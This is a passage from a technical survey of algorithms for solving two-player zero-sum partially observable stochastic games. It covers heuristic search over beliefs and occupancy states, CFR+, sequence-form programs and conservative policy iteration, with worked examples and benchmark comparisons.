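In the checkpoint games, the intruder leaves a trace on entering a location and can spend a move removing it. The number of states is a poor guide to how long a game takes to solve. The game with 964 states took almost eight times as long as the one with 4,656. The smaller game had only one defender in the first zone instead of two, and coordinating that defender with the one in the second zone was much harder.

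The patrolling games used random graphs with 7 to 15 locations. In the hardest setting, with 13 locations and attacks lasting 4 stages, the algorithm reached the target gap in 60% of the games within the 10-hour limit. In the other games, it still had bounds and usable strategies when time ran out. With attacks lasting 3 stages, its running times were generally shorter than those published for an algorithm built specifically for patrolling.

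These results are respectable for a general method, but the games are small; a 3 × 6 grid has only 18 squares. The 2020 paper improves the implementation, but the game size it highlights is still only about 4,500 states and 120,000 transitions. The improved implementation is faster because it discards linear functions and points that no longer affect the bounds, and leaves out of the belief whatever player 1 already knows, such as the pursuers' positions.

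Another option is to store beliefs more compactly, as in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019). Horák and colleagues report that this let them handle larger games in one cybersecurity setting, but without the theoretical guarantees.

The permitted gap grows only because the discount factor γ is below 1. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* drops the discount factor for games in which player 1 incurs a cost at every step until play reaches a target. Its algorithm solves a series of games, each cut off after a limited number of stages.

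### Seeing through a neural network

A vehicle or robot operates in a continuous world and gets its signals from a neural network that sorts camera images into categories, not from a table of probabilities. In 2023 Yan and colleagues extended the search to one-sided games in which player 1 perceives the environment only through such a network.

Like their earlier value iteration for continuous states, the method divides the space into finitely many regions. Each function in the lower bound can then be constant within each region, and the linear program stays finite. The method represents a belief by a finite set of weighted points.

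Their convergence theorem assumes that the game has a value, and a game with a continuum of states may not have one. Horák and colleagues did not need this assumption because their games are finite.

In the main example, a vehicle approaches a crossing. The network receives two successive positions of a pedestrian and classifies the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. Yan and colleagues trained it on a public dataset of street videos. The vehicle knows its own speed and the network's output, and chooses how hard to brake or accelerate. The pedestrian sees everything and can cross or return to the roadside. A collision lowers the vehicle's payoff and, because the game is zero-sum, raises the pedestrian's by the same amount.

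No real pedestrian does this, but the assumption makes the vehicle's guarantee hold against every pedestrian behaviour the model allows, including reckless behaviour. It also makes the vehicle prepare for behaviour it will probably never encounter. The guarantee still depends on how accurately the model represents the street.

Their other example compares a fairly precise perception network with a coarser one. A pursuer and an evader move in a continuous space, and the pursuer uses the network to identify which cell of a 3 × 3 grid it is in. With the coarser network, the pursuer repeatedly misjudges its location and moves the wrong way. It does considerably worse because the evader knows about these errors and exploits them. An average error rate would not reveal this, since an informed opponent can steer play towards the places where the network fails.

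In 2024 Yan and colleagues used a similar pursuit game to test continual resolving and inferred beliefs. They set γ to 0.7 and the reward for a capture to 100. With a two-hour limit, the search bounded the value of the starting position between 5.0699 and 6.0665. The gap is about 1, as in Horák's experiments, but here it is almost a fifth of the value. At γ = 0.7, a capture eight stages away is worth 5.8, so the bounds are consistent with either a slow but certain capture or a small chance of a quick one.

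A low discount factor also makes the problem easier. At γ = 0.7, a payoff loses 99% of its weight after 13 stages, compared with 90 stages at the 0.95 that Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček used. Once the search has finished, play takes little computation because each player solves only one linear program per stage. In the simulations, the evader's inferred belief sometimes left out positions that the pursuer still considered possible. The guarantees still hold in such cases because neither player needs to know what the other believes.

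The search depends on player 2 seeing everything that player 1 sees, but a belief can remain a sufficient summary under a weaker condition. In *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations*, Horák and Bosanský let both players be uncertain about the state, as long as each can reconstruct the other's belief. The value is then convex in the maximising player's belief and concave in the minimising player's, and their algorithm closely approximated this value in games with hundreds of states.

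## From 2020: computing strategies when both players have private information

One-sided search works because one player knows everything the other has seen, but in many games neither player does. In Adversarial Tiger, a standard test problem, one of two rooms holds a treasure and the other a tiger. Each player can enter a room or listen for clues, which are private and unreliable.

After one stage of this game, neither player knows what the other heard, or whether the other listened at all, so neither can work out the other's belief about the tiger. Value iteration needs a state that both players can see, or at least a belief that both can calculate, and this game has neither.

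### A planner who knows both strategies

Buffet, Dibangoye and colleagues (2020), in *On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs*, got around this by borrowing an idea from research on teams. An outside planner works out both players' strategies before the game starts, so it knows the strategies but not what will happen during play.

The planner keeps track of the occupancy state, the probability of every combination of a state, a private history of player 1 and a private history of player 2. Suppose the tiger is equally likely to be on the left or the right, both players listen, and each clue is independently right 80% of the time. The occupancy state after one stage is then:

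| | Both hear left | Player 1 left, player 2 right | Player 1 right, player 2 left | Both hear right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiger left** | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| **Tiger right** | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The planner's move is a pair of decision rules, x for player 1 and y for player 2. A decision rule gives a mixture of actions for each private history the player might have. From the occupancy state o and the two rules, the planner can calculate the next occupancy state o′ exactly, because chance only affects the entries of the table. This gives a recursion of Shapley's kind:

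V(o) = max over x of min over y of { E[r | o, x, y] + γV(o′) }.

The payoffs here are plain sums, without the factor 1 − γ. *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) proves that the recursion is correct for games with a fixed last stage, without assuming that the players reveal their strategies to each other.

### Why neither player can use the occupancy state

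The occupancy state depends on the strategy the opponent actually uses. If player 2 never listens, the table above is wrong, and player 1 may have no way to find out.

Delage and colleagues use a version of matching pennies to show what can go wrong. Player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails, and player 2 then guesses which. In their tests, player 1 receives 2 if both choose heads, receives 1 if both choose tails, and pays 1 otherwise.

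After the first move, the occupancy state is a single number x, the probability that player 1 chose heads. Player 2 loses 3x − 1 on average by guessing heads and 1 − 2x by guessing tails. V(x) is the smaller of these two losses. It is highest at x = 2/5, where it equals 1/5, the value of the game.

The planner has now found player 1's minimax strategy, but not player 2's. At x = 2/5, player 2 loses 1/5 on average with either guess, so always guessing tails is an optimal solution to the second stage. But if player 2 did this in a real game, player 1 could switch to tails and win 1 every time. Player 2's minimax strategy is to guess heads with probability 2/5, which can't be determined from the second stage alone.

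Researchers measure such weaknesses by exploitability, the amount by which a strategy's guarantee falls short of the value. Always guessing tails has an exploitability of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and a minimax strategy has one of 0. A strategy is ε-optimal exactly when its exploitability is at most ε. To find a strategy's guarantee, we fix the strategy and solve the POMDP that the opponent then faces. For a pair of strategies, the average exploitability is half the gap between their guarantees, so we can compute it without knowing the value.

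The planner's strategies can still carry guarantees, because a player can follow them without knowing the occupancy state. Each strategy assigns a probability distribution over actions to each of the player's own histories. Before the game, the planner has to ensure that the guarantee holds against every reply, not just the one in the plan.

### Heuristic search over occupancy states

There are infinitely many occupancy states, so a solver has to generalise from the few it visits. It can do this because V changes only gradually. Without discounting, and with h stages left,

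|V(o) − V(o′)| ≤ ½h(r_max − r_min)‖o − o′‖,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest stage payoffs and ‖o − o′‖ adds up the differences over all entries. For fixed strategies, the expected payoff is an average weighted by the entries of o. Moving probability d from some entries to others changes it by at most d times h(r_max − r_min), and d is half of ‖o − o′‖. This holds for every pair of strategies, so it also holds for the value. In the penny game, going from x = 0.4 to x = 0.5 moves a tenth of the probability. The bound allows V to change by 0.3, and it actually changes by 0.2.

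The algorithm builds the upper bound on V from stored strategies for player 2. With each strategy, it stores a limit on player 1's expected payoff from each of player 1's private histories, which holds even if player 1 replies perfectly. These limits depend on what player 1's history reveals about player 2's. In the tiger example, if player 1 has heard left, the probability that player 2 heard left too is 68%. The algorithm can reuse the limits unchanged in another occupancy state if these conditional probabilities are the same and only the probabilities of player 1's histories differ. Otherwise it adds a correction from the continuity bound. The lower bound works the same way with the players swapped.

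In the penny game, suppose the algorithm has stored two strategies for player 2. "Guess heads" gives player 1 a payoff of 2 if player 1 chose heads and −1 if tails, and "guess tails" gives −1 and 1. For the first stage, the algorithm solves a linear program that maximises z subject to z ≤ 3x − 1 and z ≤ 1 − 2x, where x is the probability that player 1 chooses heads. The solution is x = 2/5. The dual program gives the two stored strategies weights of 2/5 and 3/5, and this lottery holds player 1's expected payoff to 1/5 whatever player 1 does. The algorithm therefore takes player 2's strategy from the dual at the start of the game, where player 1 can still deviate, and not from the second stage.

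The full algorithm of Delage and colleagues follows the pattern of one-sided search.

1. From the initial occupancy state, choose player 1's rule using the upper bound and player 2's using the lower bound. Calculate the next occupancy state and repeat.
2. Stop going forward when the gap between the bounds is small enough. On reaching the last stage, solve it exactly.
3. Go back through the stages. At each one, solve the dual programs and store the resulting lotteries, with their numbers, for use at the stage before.
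4. Start again, until the gap at the initial occupancy state is at most ε.

As in one-sided games, the algorithm stops in finite time because finitely many small neighbourhoods cover the whole space of occupancy states. If the game has no last stage, discounting limits how deep the search must go.

An algorithm that finishes in finite time can still take far too long to be useful, because the number of neighbourhoods grows very quickly with the number of private histories. In Adversarial Tiger, player 1 has three actions and two possible observations, so each history can continue in six ways at each stage. That makes 216 histories after three stages and about ten million after nine. Merging histories that lead to the same probabilities helps a great deal in some games and hardly at all in others.

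### The rival approach: the game tree

A game with a fixed last stage can also be drawn as a tree and solved without occupancy states, for example with the sequence-form linear program that Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel developed in the 1990s. This program has one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions and observations, equal to the product of the probabilities with which the player chooses the actions in that sequence. Expected payoffs are linear in these products, so a single linear program solves the whole game exactly.

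Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in 2007. It needs no linear programs.

1. Begin with an even mixture at every private history.
2. Go through the whole tree. For each private history and action, calculate how much more the action would have earned than the current mixture.
3. Multiply this difference, the regret, by the probability that chance and the opponent allow play to reach that history, and add it to a running total.
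4. In the next round, choose each action with a probability proportional to its total if the total is positive. If no total is positive, mix evenly.

The regret is called counterfactual because the weight in step 3 leaves out the player's own probability of reaching that history, as if the player had been trying to reach it. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate histories. Each of those regrets grows only like √n over n rounds, so the player's average regret per round falls like 1/√n.

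Small regrets make the average strategies nearly optimal. Suppose player 1 has averaged u per round, and the best fixed strategies would have improved the players' averages by e₁ and e₂. Then no fixed strategy would have earned player 1 more than u + e₁ per round against the strategies player 2 used. Playing player 2's average strategy is equivalent to drawing one of those strategies at random, so it holds player 1 to at most u + e₁. By the same reasoning, player 1's average strategy guarantees at least u − e₂. The game's value lies between these two bounds, so both average strategies are within e₁ + e₂ of optimal. For an average strategy to be equivalent to a random draw, it must give more weight at each history to the rounds in which the player's own strategy was more likely to reach that history.

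Here are the first four rounds in the penny game, if both players update at the same time:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses heads** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.406 |
| **Player 2 guesses heads** | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| **Expected payoff** | 0.25 | −1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |

The average regrets are 0.5 for player 1 and 0.0625 for player 2. Player 1's average strategy guarantees 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875, and player 2's limits player 1 to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. Player 1's guarantee is close to the value of 0.2, but player 2's limit is still far above it. The strategies from round 4 alone are much worse, since player 1 never chooses heads in that round and so guarantees only −1.

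Most of the comparisons below use CFR+, Tammelin's 2014 version, which resets negative totals to zero. Programs that combine CFR with continual resolving have beaten top professionals at poker. Plain CFR's weakness is that it has to go through the whole tree in every round.

### The first comparison

Delage and colleagues gave each method an hour on a laptop to bring the gap between the two players' guarantees below 1% of the largest possible gap. Besides the two Tiger games and matching pennies, they used Recycling, which has two cleaning robots, and Mabc, in which two senders share a channel. Recycling and Mabc were originally team problems, made zero-sum by having player 2 minimise the payoff.

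| Game and number of stages | Heuristic search | Sequence form | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, 6 | 8 minutes | 2 seconds | 1 minute |
| Mabc, 3 | 27 seconds | 1 second | 1 minute |
| Mabc, 4 | gap of 4.4% | 3 seconds | 47 minutes |
| Adversarial Tiger, 4 | gap of 2.6% | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Recycling, 4 | gap of 4.9% | 13 seconds | gap of 1.5% |
| Competitive Tiger, 4 | gap of 4.8% | 14 minutes | no result |
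| Competitive Tiger, 5 | gap of 53.3% | no result | no result |

The search was usually outperformed, and the sequence-form program was the fastest method, or tied for fastest, whenever it finished. In the largest games, the search produced usable bounds and the other two methods produced none, but a gap of 53% is too wide to count as a solution. The case for the occupancy approach in 2022 was mostly theoretical.

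### A reduction that loses nothing

Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, wanted a fully observed game that would represent the original without any repairs. They call a reduction lossless if

- every pair of strategies has the same payoff in both games
- the equilibria of the two games correspond
- the players neither gain nor lose information.

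The earlier occupancy game fails the second test because its players choose as if they could see the occupancy state, which is why "always guess tails" could look like a solution. Another approach, in which the players announce their strategies publicly, also fails the test and can produce highly exploitable strategies.

Their solution is to give each player a separate state, called an occupancy set, which contains every occupancy state consistent with that player's own decision rules so far, whatever rules the opponent has used. A player can always compute this set because it doesn't depend on the rules the opponent actually used. Given both players' rules, the two sets share exactly one occupancy state, the true one.

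In the penny game, player 2 does nothing that matters at the first stage, so player 2's occupancy set after that stage contains every x from 0 to 1. Player 2 has to choose one guessing rule for the whole set, which removes the inconsistency. If player 2 guesses heads with probability y, the worst case is the larger of 3y − 1 and 1 − 2y, which is lowest at y = 2/5.

This reduction nearly restates the definition of a minimax strategy, and whole sets of occupancy states are impractical to compute with. It is still useful in practice because the worst case over a set comes from the values of the occupancy states in it, so a solver can work with those states and extract a safe strategy afterwards.

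The solver is a form of point-based value iteration, which updates the value only at a sample of points. It stores continuation plans for player 1, each with several linear functions, one for each way player 2 might respond. To evaluate a plan, the solver takes the most damaging response separately for each of player 2's private histories and averages the results. The value estimate is the highest of these averages, and a linear program finds the decision rule that improves it. The solver expands the sample by adding the points farthest from those already in it.

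Escudie and colleagues also bound the exploitability of the result. Let δ be the largest distance from any reachable point to the nearest sample point. If stage payoffs are at most 1 in absolute value, the bound for ten stages is about 220δ when γ is close to 1. Guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.1 would require a sample point within about 0.0005 of every reachable point, so the bound mainly shows that the method converges as the sample gets denser.

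In tests with a two-hour limit, the method did much better than its predecessor. With seven stages, the best of its three variants reached exploitabilities of 0.00 on Adversarial Tiger and Mabc, and 0.02 on Recycling and Competitive Tiger. Heuristic search ran out of time on all four, and CFR+ ran out of memory. With ten stages, the method still produced strategies in every game tested, but measuring their exploitability would have taken too long, so their quality is unknown.

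The algorithm performed worst on pursuit games. In the four-stage games, whose estimated values lay between −28 and 0, the exploitabilities of its three variants ranged from 0 to 95. The variant that discarded the most stored information did best, with exploitabilities of 0, 1 and 6 in the three games. But discarding both plans and sample points in this way can void the formal guarantee.

### Splitting each stage in two

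Each update in the 2025 method solves one large linear program, which contains player 1's decision rule, every stored plan, and all of player 2's possible actions and observations. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, February 2026) splits this update into two steps. The planner first fixes player 1's decision rule and then chooses player 2's, though the players still move at the same time. Bertsekas used much the same separation to repair policy iteration, and it leaves the value unchanged here for the same reason.

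The first half-stage now needs one small linear program for each stored plan, with player 1's rule as the unknown. The second half-stage needs a single program, which computes how player 2's actions and observations affect the plans stored for the next stage. This program has about as many constraints as the old one but does not include player 1's rule.

Escudie and colleagues describe the update as polynomial, which here means polynomial in the number of private histories and stored functions. Both can grow exponentially with the number of stages. The 2025 update was already polynomial in this sense, so the improvement is in speed.

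The method is often a large improvement. On Adversarial Tiger with ten stages, the time fell from 7,648 seconds to 287, and the exploitability fell from 0.05 to 0.02. On Recycling with seven stages, the time fell from 1,969 seconds to 84. The method also solved Adversarial Tiger with 12 stages to within 0.02, but at 14 stages the exploitability rose to 0.18.

The new method was slower than the old one on Recycling with three or four stages. On Competitive Tiger with four, five and seven stages, it was faster but ended with a slightly higher exploitability, despite the paper's claim that the new method's exploitability was never higher. CFR+ remained the better choice for some short games. On Mabc with four stages, it took 4 seconds and the new method took 15, and both reached an exploitability of 0.00. But CFR+ again ran out of memory on most of the longer games.

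### Conservative policy iteration

Point-based methods spend much of their time on occupancy states that good players would never reach. In October 2026, Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye proposed in *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs* to keep just one strategy per player and improve it along the path the two strategies produce.

1. Starting from the initial occupancy state, follow the current strategies to the last stage.
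2. Go back through the stages. At each one, keep the player's later rules fixed, assume that the opponent will respond to them in the most damaging way, and find the best rule for this stage with a linear program.
3. Move the current rule only part of the way: new rule = (1 − α) · old rule + α · improved rule.
4. Mix in a little random play, so that no history drops out of the calculation, and repeat.

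Like Hoffman and Karp's policy iteration, the method evaluates a strategy by what it guarantees. But it updates both players' strategies at once, and each player's improvement depends on an occupancy state that the other player is also changing. It takes small steps to keep one player's change from undoing the other's progress. It evaluates only the current plan, so it doesn't need a growing collection of plans. However, its reduction is not strictly lossless, because it replaces the opponent with an imaginary one who makes decisions on the planner's terms.

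Escudie and colleagues prove that the strategies converge to the set of Nash equilibria, which in these games are pairs of minimax strategies. The theorem gives no rate, and it requires that

- the step sizes α add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as in minimax-Q
- the random disturbances average out
- the linear programs are exact and follow the idealised continuous version of the updates closely enough
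- the updates keep covering all the relevant occupancy states
- the strategies are "regular", which includes the opponent having only one best response.

The last condition is a serious restriction, because a minimax mixture usually leaves the opponent with several best responses. In the penny game, suppose player 1 chooses heads with probability 2/5 and player 2 always guesses tails. Player 1 can't improve the guarantee, and player 2 can't improve while the occupancy state stays fixed, since both guesses have an expected loss of 1/5. The updates can therefore leave both strategies unchanged, although player 2's strategy has an exploitability of 0.8. This may be rare in practice. Escudie and colleagues report an exploitability of 0 on their matching-pennies benchmark, even with 50 stages.

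The method's main strength is long games. On Mabc with 100 stages, it reached an exploitability of 0.03 in 1,920 seconds, while CFR+ reached 0.2 in 10,042 seconds. On Recycling with 100 stages, its exploitability was 0.68, which is high for a game with a value of about 4.9, but CFR+ only got down to 2. The 2025 method did not finish either game.

With ten stages, the picture is more mixed. Each cell gives the time in seconds and then the exploitability.

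| Method | Adversarial Tiger | Recycling | Mabc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 method, February tests | 7,648; 0.05 | 23,798; 0.05 | out of time |
| Sequential method, February tests | 287; 0.02 | 1,616; 0.00 | 1,377; 0.05 |
| 2025 method, October tests | 956; 0.18 | 3,232; 0.06 | 637; 0.01 |
| Conservative policy iteration, October tests | 824; 0.24 | 505; 0.07 | 100; 0.01 |
| CFR+, October tests | 3,901; 0.30 | 1,249; 0.15 | 380; 0.02 |

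Conservative policy iteration was the fastest of the three methods in the October tests, but the 2025 method found less exploitable strategies on Adversarial Tiger and Recycling. The 2025 method's results differ so much between the two papers that comparing times across them is risky. Even so, the October paper's main comparison should have included the sequential method, which in the February results found far less exploitable strategies on the first two games than any method in the October tests.

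CFR+ ran out of memory on all three of these games in February. In October it finished them, and reached 100 stages, because Escudie and colleagues ran it on a version of the game that merges equivalent private histories. Much of its earlier memory problem therefore came from how the tests represented the game. The sequence-form program, which did best in most of the 2022 comparisons, is missing from the main tables of all three later papers. It solved four-stage Adversarial Tiger in 8 seconds in 2022, and the sequential method took 10 seconds in 2026.
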